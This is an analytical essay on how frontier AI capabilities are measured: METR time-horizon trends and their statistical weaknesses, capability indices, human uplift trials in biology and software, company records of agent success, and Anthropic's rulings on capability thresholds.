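METR extended the scale on 20 November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and tasks that are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that the leading models can complete has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

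A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the original rate of doubling every seven months. Most of that difference had appeared before the update: in January, METR had already estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, with an interval from 107 to 161 days. The new estimate of about 110 days is inside that interval, so it isn't clear evidence that progress has become faster still.

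Results differed on the open-ended tasks. METR wanted to test abilities that matter for automating AI research, some of which require judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's employees considered none of the designs useful. How much this means depends on how many designs they scored and how many of their own first drafts they would have considered useful.

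In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had included a similar task, a set of rated conceptual arguments, among the five it gave Claude Opus 5.5 in September. These tasks are harder to score than software tasks because the testers have to decide whose ratings count as correct. If experts disagree about an argument, a model can lose points for holding a reasonable minority view.

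Training probably explains part of the difference between the two kinds of task. Reinforcement learning works well when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as when choosing a research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the same article, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models did poorly on them. A developer can therefore use the week-long horizon as evidence about programming tasks with clear goals, but not about deciding what to work on.

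### When the human times are wrong

METR's standard calculation treats the human times behind every horizon as exact, but they are uncertain because some tasks had only a few successful attempts and others had none. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included this uncertainty in the calculation, which widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%.

METR averages only the times of successful attempts, which can make tasks look shorter than they are, because someone who gave up after six hours might have needed ten. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, the estimated task lengths increased and models' horizons rose by 28 to 47%. A larger error is possible if METR's contractors are consistently faster or slower than the people readers have in mind. If that difference were as large as the typical difference between individuals, the horizons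 would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported horizon of 12 hours could correspond to anything from about 5 to 28 hours.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If METR's times are all too short by the same factor, so is every model's horizon, and the rate of growth stays the same. A 2.3-fold error is 1.2 doublings, so at the current rate it would shift the date when models reach a given horizon by a little over four months.

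This reasoning fails if the error grows or shrinks with the length of the task. For example, METR may have given the hardest tasks to its best people, who would finish them faster than the people who did the easy tasks would have. The horizons of the newest models would then be too low compared with those of the older ones. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data and has asked METR for it.

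The choice of tasks affects the trend more than the timing errors that ErnestScribbler could test. When METR changed its task set in January, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These and smaller changes for other models shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR also changed the software that runs its tests, but this had much less effect. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty because it had no strict rule for choosing them.

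A model's horizon can also depend heavily on a few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the first task set had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the leading models of the time, so solving one or two more could noticeably raise a model's horizon. Most of the 14 were security puzzles and machine learning tasks, which developers train their models on for commercial reasons. That training can raise a model's horizon faster than its ability at other work, even if the developer doesn't cheat.

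METR has checked its trend against nine benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, computer use and self-driving, and found similar rates of growth, though the horizons were very different. A critic writing on Transformer, a site that covers AI, does not accept this as independent confirmation, arguing that many of the human times are guesses, the tasks are also unrealistic, and developers train for all of them. This objection is strongest against using the benchmarks to predict performance at ordinary jobs. The benchmarks still make it less likely that the growth comes only from METR's choice of software tasks.

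### Whether each doubling is the same amount of progress

METR's formula assumes that each doubling in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examines this assumption using the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. It uses *item-response theory*, a set of methods that psychologists developed for exams. These methods estimate a task's difficulty from which models solve it, rather than from how long people take. A task that only the strongest models solve gets a high difficulty even if people finish it in ten minutes.

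Fithian then fitted a flexible curve called a *spline* to convert human time into difficulty for AI. The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range, as METR assumes, but it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means a 30-minute task in this set is barely harder for a model than a 2-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian's estimates also predict held-out data better than the standard estimates do.

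METR estimates a time horizon of about 3.6 minutes for GPT-4 and one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so models crossed most of the flat stretch between those two releases. Some of the rapid growth in that period may have come from the choice of scale. The finding is consistent with ErnestScribbler's stable doubling times, because a horizon can double at a steady rate while the improvement behind each doubling varies.

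*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four plausible growth curves to METR's data using another version of item-response theory. All four match the past about equally well but give developers very different forecasts. A steady doubling time is a simple assumption that has done well so far, but the data don't rule out faster or slower growth from here.

### Whether 50% is too low a standard

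A common objection to the time horizon is that no employer would hand work to someone who fails half the time. METR also reports 80% horizons, but a one-in-five failure rate would still be too high for many jobs. Critics would like a 99% horizon.

METR replies that it can't measure this accurately. It would need many more tasks, including very short ones that are difficult to design and time. In the earlier example, the model with a 4-hour horizon at 50% has a horizon of only about 70 seconds at 99%. Faulty tasks would also distort the result, because no model can reach 99% if 2% of the tasks are impossible. METR also says that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and it expects the same for horizons at higher levels of success.

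The reply is convincing about measurement but less so about the trend. The 80% horizon is not fully separate evidence, because METR reads both horizons off the same two-parameter curve. METR (2026) acknowledges in a note on the measure's limitations that when a model gets better at very long tasks, its fitted curve can become flatter, which may lower its 80% horizon. In the example, if progress on long tasks raised the 50% horizon from 4 to 5 hours and reduced the slope from 0.6 to 0.5, the 80% horizon would fall from 48 to 44 minutes, although the model had got no worse at anything. METR says a more flexible curve would be better, but it chose the simple one partly because it is easy to understand. The title of *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* makes a stronger criticism, that the 80% horizons are "an order of magnitude off".

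Even if horizons at every success rate grow equally fast, a company deciding whether to let a model work unsupervised needs to know how long a task the model can do reliably today, and it can't learn that from the 50% horizon. For dangerous abilities, 50% may be too high a standard, because an attacker may be able to try many times. When AISI measured 80% horizons for security tasks, it found that token budgets can matter as much as the choice of success rate.

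### One number from many benchmarks

Another way to extend the scale is to combine many tests, so that a hard benchmark takes over as models saturate an easier one. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with public benchmark scores. It uses the same mathematics as item-response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of single tasks. In its basic form, the predicted score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

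score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's overall capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best match all the published scores at once. The index consists of the values of *C*, rescaled for convenience.

The method can compare models that have never taken the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark, a new model scores 73% on a hard one, and a third model scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. If *a* is 1 for both benchmarks, the third model's scores imply that the hard benchmark is 3 units more difficult. The old model's capability equals the difficulty of the easy benchmark, and the new model's capability is 1 unit above the difficulty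 of the hard one. The new model is therefore 4 units ahead of the old one, although their raw scores differ by only 23 points.

Combining many benchmarks reduces the effect of chance and of a fault in any one of them, but it doesn't remove errors that the benchmarks share. A company's models will score too high on the index if they saw the answers to several benchmarks in training, and too low if they were run with a poor scaffold. GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, for example, depends heavily on which of ARC Prize's two setups the calculation uses. The formula also assumes that a good enough model can approach 100%, which may not be possible if some tasks are broken. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified suggested a practical limit of about 84%, so the formula could overestimate that benchmark's difficulty.

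An index also hides differences between abilities, since two models can have the same score when one is better at biology and the other at hacking. A developer can use an index to check whether a new model is roughly as capable as an old one, but needs separate tests for each danger. Most benchmarks consist of questions or tasks that a program can mark, so the index mainly measures progress on that kind of work. *METR Time Horizons* notes that Epoch's index sped up in early 2024, at about the time METR's trend did. This suggests that the acceleration wasn't limited to METR's tasks, but both measures could have missed slower progress on work that requires judgement.

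Anthropic has its own index, AECI, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* as an internal version of Epoch's. AECI matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated research refers to the speed of progress, which has to be measured. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used AECI as part of its evidence. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

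An index can rank models even if its units are unequal, but it needs equal units to measure how fast models are improving. Suppose an index rose by 10 points one year and 20 the next. The pace of progress doubled only if a point near the top of the scale represents as much improvement as a point lower down. The formula assumes that it does, much as METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time is equally hard, which Fithian found was wrong for one stretch. METR had other evidence that pointed to acceleration, but Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative from the published report, saying that it could help other AI developers. Outsiders therefore can't judge how well the other evidence makes up for the weaknesses of the index.

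Some forecasters convert ECI scores back into time horizons for models that METR hasn't measured, which combines the errors of both methods. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared such estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's.

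## Trials with people and records of real work

A time horizon describes how well a model works alone on test tasks. But whether the model would help a criminal or speed up a research team also depends on the people using it and on everything else the job requires. *Uplift* is how much better people do a task with a model than without it. Researchers can measure it with a randomised trial, in which they give a randomly chosen group access to the model. AI companies also keep records of how their own staff use AI, and these records can show how models perform on real work.

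### Why uplift trials come closer to real harm

Even if a model answers 90% of a set of virology questions correctly, a novice benefits only if they ask the right questions, notice the wrong answers and carry out the instructions by hand. If the novice could have found the same information with a search engine, the model adds nothing. An uplift trial accounts for all of this by comparing people who have a model with people who have only the internet.

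Random assignment lets researchers attribute the difference to the model, because it makes the two groups similar on average. If people chose for themselves, those who used AI might be more skilled or motivated than those who didn't. Researchers often report the result as a *risk ratio*, the success rate with the model divided by the success rate without it. A ratio of 2 means people succeed twice as often with the model.

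### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in biology, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked on their devices. The models ran without the filters that normally screen out dangerous biology requests.

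Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attended 37 on average, for a total of more than 22,000 hours. Three core tasks represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing particles of a harmless virus. Participants received goals but no instructions and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

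| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Hong and colleagues preregistered completion of all three core tasks as their main outcome. The trial detected no benefit from the models on that measure, but it could easily have missed one. The 95% interval for the risk ratio ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by 2.6.

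The tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and a panel of subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. With so few successes in either group, the researchers calculate that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

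The partial results look better for the models. People with AI completed the cell-growing task about six days earlier on average. They also succeeded at it more often. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance in the full group and reached it among regular attenders, but the comparison among regular attenders is less trustworthy because people may have dropped out of the two groups for different reasons. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that a model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, and probably no more than 2.6 times. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome.

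Participants' conversations with the models help explain why the benefit was small. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Heavy users of the models did no better at growing cells than light users.

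The trial therefore shows what typical novices got from the models after four hours of training. A determined group with better prompts and tools might get more, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. In other respects the trial was easier than a real attack, because participants were given a laboratory and materials, some steps were simplified, and the tasks did not have to be joined into one continuous project.

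### Quicker trials without a laboratory

Most earlier public studies of uplift in biology asked people to write plans or find information. According to Hong and colleagues, the few hands-on studies, including one by Anthropic in 2025, had ten or fewer participants, lasted only briefly, or both.

A planning trial can finish much sooner because nobody has to wait for cells to grow. But the result depends on how experts mark the plans, and a plan that reads well may still fail in the laboratory. In the 2025 trial's DNA task, for example, participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but they asked for the right materials no more often. Markers impressed by a quick and confident start might have counted it as uplift.

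Researchers can also give people benchmark questions to answer with a model's help. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people from fields such as English and philosophy worked on written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, took on longer computing tasks, usually one each. The model can also take the same test alone, which provides a useful comparison. If it scores higher alone than a novice does with its help, the novice is failing to make full use of the model's abilities. These tests can't show whether anyone could carry out the work by hand.

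### Why a null result goes out of date

Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the last session. Their participants used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during the trial, and participants had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks. Since then, the leading models' time horizons on software tasks have grown from a few hours to about a working week. Progress in software doesn't translate directly into progress in biology, but a better model could well stop making mistakes in DNA sequences.

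A positive result would have stayed useful for longer. If novices had succeeded twice as often with o3, a developer could reasonably assume that they would do at least as well with a stronger model, unless its safeguards got in the way. A null result doesn't show that a stronger model wouldn't help, for the same reason that a failed test doesn't set an upper bound on what a model can do.

An old trial can still help explain why people failed. If novices ruined their cells through clumsy handling, a model that knows more biology might not help them much, but if the model gave them the wrong sequence, a newer one might remove the obstacle entirely. A developer could ask a new model the questions that participants asked in 2025 and count how many of the old model's mistakes it repeats. This would take days rather than months and would show whether the null result still deserved any weight, though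 it wouldn't measure uplift.

### The programmers who wouldn't work without AI

Trials of beneficial uses have had a different problem. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with experienced programmers who maintain open-source software. Each programmer listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% *longer* with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer, according to a later update (METR, 2026). That finding applies to the tools of February to June 2025 and is now mostly of historical interest.

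METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. This time AI seemed to speed up the work. Tasks took returning programmers 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and new recruits 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result is statistically significant, and METR considers both unreliable and probably underestimates of the time saved.

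The problem was that programmers chose whether to join, and which tasks to submit, before METR randomly assigned the tasks to be done with or without AI. More of them now refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably added to the refusals. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them by hand. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

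In a hypothetical example, a programmer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand. With AI, six would take 9 hours each and four would take 2 hours each, cutting the total from 100 hours to 62, a saving of 38%. If the programmer submits only the six tasks where AI helps least, the trial will find a saving of 10%. Random assignment can't correct this underestimate, because the four tasks where AI helps most never enter the trial.

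METR found other problems. Some programmers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. People who used agents also had trouble saying how long a task had taken, because they often worked on something else while the agent ran.

These problems all get worse as AI becomes more useful. Biology trials could face them too, since the comparison group must go without AI for weeks. In the 2025 trial, only four of the 76 people in the internet group reported using AI tools to help with the study. But volunteers who rely on AI for most of their reading and writing may be less willing to give it up.

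### How OpenAI and Google measure success on their own work

Companies can study their own records without recruiting participants, and the records cover the models that staff are using now. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes how the company measured whether its coding agents succeed at the tasks its researchers give them. An AI agent classified the work sessions, estimated how long each task would have taken a person, and judged whether the coding agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out sessions with an uncertain outcome.

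Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026 for tasks of several lengths, but the agents still needed a lot of help. People stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks lasting 4 to 8 hours.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes could bias the success rate in either direction. Suppose 45 of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 25 clearly failed and 30 were unclear. The reported success rate would be 45 out of 70, or 64%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 45% to 75%. Agents may succeed more often when the outcome is easy to check, for the same reasons they do better on benchmarks than on messy work.

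OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, followed in November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving *inference*, which means running a finished model.

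In September OpenAI had announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent can meet that description and still fail more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks, because the intern works under human direction and the 46% success rate counts only tasks completed without help. A company that wants to know how much its researchers can get done with agents needs the assisted rate, while the unassisted rate is more relevant to what a model could do without supervision.

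An overall success rate is also hard to interpret when success varies widely between kinds of task. Suppose a team gives its agents equal numbers of training-run checks and complex inference tasks. At the rates above, the agents would succeed 52% of the time. If the team came to trust them more and raised the share of inference tasks to 70%, the success rate would fall to 41%, even though the agents had not gotten worse. OpenAI reports that its researchers increasingly hand over longer and higher-level tasks, so its success rates may understate how much the agents have improved.

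OpenAI also publishes simpler counts. By mid-August, its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. Researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, and asking fewer questions in an internal technical support channel. OpenAI notes that such figures are easy to collect but hard to interpret. For example, its computing power had also grown, which would allow more experiments even without better agents.

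Google's safety report on its model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), is more cautious about the company's own work, finding no significant acceleration of AI research and development from end to end. It says AI is automating some components of the work, but people remain involved. Speeding up some components may do little for the whole if researchers then spend their time waiting for computing power or deciding what to try next.

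### Whether benchmark horizons are 33 times too long

The ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google at the end of the previous section come from Naam, who uses them to argue that popular forecasts of AI progress are badly wrong. Each ratio compares a time horizon converted from Epoch's index with the length of task at which the company's own agents succeed 80% of the time.

Naam also made the comparison for the best model available on 1 September 2026. Its estimated horizon was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply that agents reach 80% success on tasks of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. If the ratio of 33 was also calculated from the 12-minute figure, the benchmark horizon used for it was about 6.6 hours.

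The two quantities share a name but differ in several ways. METR mostly measures how long tasks take people who are new to the project, whereas OpenAI's times are estimates by an AI classifier. If the classifier's estimates are for a researcher who already knows the code and works three times as fast as a newcomer, a 12-minute task at OpenAI would take 36 minutes by METR's measure. That alone would reduce the ratio from 33 to 11. METR's tasks are also tidier, while researchers may give an agent a vague request or one that depends on a conversation it had no access to.

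Impossible tasks, which Naam's critics have also raised, could account for much of the gap. In the previous section's example, a model with a 4-hour horizon at 50% and a slope of 0.6 had an 80% horizon of 48 minutes. Suppose that 15% of the requests at a company are impossible, such as a request to fix a bug that doesn't exist. The model can then succeed at 85% of requests at most, so to reach 80% overall it has to succeed at 94% of the possible ones, which it does only on tasks of about 10 minutes or less. Its 80% horizon therefore falls from 48 minutes to about 10, while its 50% horizon falls only from 4 hours to about 2 hours 40 minutes.

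OpenAI's own figures suggest that its agents fail short tasks fairly often for reasons that have little to do with the tasks' length. Agents that complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided probably have a 50% horizon of around 2 hours, about ten times the 12 minutes implied at 80%. In METR's early data, the 50% horizon was only about five times the 80% horizon. Comparing horizons at 50% would therefore roughly halve Naam's ratio of 33, assuming that all these figures describe similar models and tasks.

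Naam is right that forecasters shouldn't read a benchmark horizon as the length of job that a company can hand over to an agent. METR's finding that agents do worse on messier tasks supports this. But the ratio of 33 combines differences in people, tasks, scoring and success rate, so it can't serve as a conversion factor. For example, a security team with a well-specified target may get much closer to the benchmark result than a researcher with a half-formed idea.

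Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predict. This argument may be stronger, because many of the differences between METR's tasks and OpenAI's stay the same over time and so don't affect the rate of growth. But researchers may give better agents harder work. A two-hour task in October could be less clearly specified than one in June, and the horizon would then grow more slowly than the agents' ability.

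### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Success on individual tasks doesn't show whether a company's research as a whole is moving faster. METR tried to find out at Anthropic, where the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

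The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices of method gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Since 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration, the result is less certain than the 95% interval alone suggests.

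The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump at Claude Mythos with no lasting change of pace. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a single jump less plausible, but the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case some of the acceleration may not be real, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

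Even if Anthropic is progressing nearly twice as fast as before, AI may not be the cause, since more computing power and more staff would also speed up research. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, though it thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. If the contributions add up, 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 is 0.72, so without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate. A trial could test this by having some researchers work without AI. METR had no such comparison group, so its 80% is a judgement based on interviews and internal data.

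Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) starts from that figure and concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, although others at METR disagree.

The argument can work in one standard economic model. If coding has a weight of *s* in research and everything else stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies research output by 8ˢ. With a weight of one-third, output doubles. This assumes, as Kwa does, that a line of code is worth as much as before. If AI-written code were twice as long for the same job, the real increase would be only fourfold, and research output would rise by a factor of about 1.6.

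Asking staff how much AI helps them is also a poor substitute for a control group. METR gave Anthropic's survey of its own staff little weight, partly because earlier research had shown that people are poor judges of this.

### What the redactions do to the evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, so most of the key evidence is missing. METR could still publish its main conclusions, state that Anthropic had removed material, and say which findings depended on that material. METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

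Readers therefore have to take part of the case on trust, but they have good reasons to give METR's judgement some weight. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it access to their models. Mowshowitz adds that the METR team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes wishful thinking a less likely explanation.

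But METR also says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. A trustworthy summary of a simple count would be almost as good as the original, but a second opinion is most useful for ambiguous evidence like this, because other experts might reach a different conclusion. Without the removed material, they can't check whether METR overlooked an explanation. On the public evidence alone, acceleration looks likely, but a figure of 1.4 is about as defensible as 1.9.

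One detail that METR did publish shows how much a summary can leave out. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2. It said this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a true figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement accurately summarized the central estimate, but readers couldn't tell from it how close Anthropic was to its own threshold of doubled progress.

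After reading the private version, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. However, METR considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

### Adding a control group to workplace records

METR has suggested several ways to improve its software trial. It could run shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, so that fewer people refuse to take part. It could give everyone the same tasks, so that programmers can't hold back the ones that suit AI best. It could also have each person use AI for all of their tasks or none of them. Programmers would then withhold fewer tasks, but even fewer AI enthusiasts would agree to take part, and the trial would need more people to detect the same effect.

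An AI company could instead add random assignment to the records it already keeps. When a new model is ready for internal use, the company could give it to a random half of its research teams immediately and to the rest a month later. The delay would create a control group for testing a current model without requiring anyone to give up AI altogether. A month may be too short to see a difference in research progress, but there could be a difference in the number of experiments completed or bugs fixed. Because teams share code and results, teams without the model would also benefit from it somewhat, so the comparison would understate its effect.

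The company would have to track what the waiting teams do instead. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted experiments on its Astra model for security reasons. In the following week, the computing power going to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning work it analysed fell by 59%, but increased use by other kinds of model made up about 85% of the drop. Teams waiting for a new assistant would probably make do with the previous one similarly. The experiment would then give the company direct evidence of how much more the new model helps than the previous one, but it couldn't show how much AI as a whole has sped up research since 2024.

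## How developers have ruled on their own models

Before releasing a model, a developer has to decide which capability thresholds the model has crossed, even if trials are unfinished and test results conflict. The developer publishes these rulings in system cards and risk reports, along with some of the evidence. Outsiders can then compare what the developer wanted to show, what evidence it had and what it decided.

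### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 was capable of seriously helping people with modest resources and expertise to make chemical or biological weapons, though it also had no proof that the model had crossed this threshold. It therefore released Opus 4 under *AI Safety Level 3* (ASL-3), the set of safeguards it had prepared for models above the threshold. Anthropic says these include classifiers, separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material.

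Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, alongside Claude Opus 4 without ASL-3 safeguards, because it "remained below the thresholds of concern". Part of the support for this ruling was that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4. This comparison doesn't establish that Sonnet 4 was below the thresholds, because Anthropic hadn't judged Opus 4 safe without the safeguards. A model can be weaker than Opus 4 and still be above a threshold that Opus 4 may have passed. Anthropic also published many test scores for Sonnet 4, but mostly didn't explain what its thresholds for those tests meant or which results had determined the ruling.

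### The survey of 16 staff

By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated Anthropic's automated tests of research ability, so the tests could no longer show that the model was below any capability threshold. Anthropic still had to decide whether the model could automate the work of the company's researchers. Anthropic ruled that the model hadn't crossed that threshold, and relied on a survey of 16 of its staff.

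Such a survey has an advantage over the tests because the staff know the work that the threshold describes, much of which is too messy for a program to grade. But 16 people is a small sample. Even if all 16 had given the same answer, up to 17% of similar staff could disagree, by the formula used earlier for repeated failures. A larger survey would reduce that uncertainty, but the respondents would still work for the company that wants to release the model. They may also misjudge how much AI helps them, which was one of METR's concerns about a later Anthropic survey.

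Later that month Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It said that some models had clearly approached its thresholds, but that it had been unable to tell whether they had passed them. It wrote that the science of evaluation "isn't well-developed enough to provide dispositive answers", meaning conclusive ones, and gave the example of the "zone of ambiguity" in biology described earlier.

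Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report explains how the models' abilities, the threats and the safeguards relate to each other, and estimates the overall risk. This lets the company state how confident it is instead of only giving a pass or fail. In the August 2026 report, for example, Anthropic calls it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects all their behaviour. If they do, the company considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

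The August report also describes thresholds for automated research and for novel weapons that Anthropic had revised since its previous report. A company may have good reasons to revise a vague threshold, but "below the threshold" may then mean different things in successive reports, so readers can't compare the rulings to see how close the models are getting to a threshold.

### Anthropic's rulings in the second half of 2026

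Anthropic relies heavily on comparing its less powerful models with its other models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 says that the model "does not advance our capability frontier" because the company already has stronger ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, similarly argues that the model is "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5. This argument is stronger than the one for Sonnet 4 because Anthropic had already assessed Fable 5 and released it to the public. However, a model that is no better overall may still be better at one dangerous task, so Anthropic also has to check each danger separately.

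Developers can't rely on comparison to rule on the strongest model. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was much more capable than earlier models. In June 2026, Anthropic released that model's successor in two forms. Claude Fable 5, the general version, blocks certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, available to approved users, is the same underlying model with fewer restrictions.

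Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, concludes that the model reaches CB-1, the threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons. It also concludes, "with some uncertainty", that the model falls short of CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic also judges the risk from automated AI research to be low.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, on similar terms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing useful work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic's ruling that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold for automated research is more controversial, because one day later the company announced, based on a forecast, that it had met the threshold. The system card gave no indication that this announcement was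 coming. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses the ruling under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here".

### METR's reviews of Mythos 5 and 5.1

Outside reviewers can check such rulings, but they also have trouble setting upper bounds. METR could still give a range when it examined OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, estimating a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. It had already concluded that modest improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to create serious risks from automated research, and this model looked like a modest improvement. The top of the interval was under six hours, which supported that conclusion.

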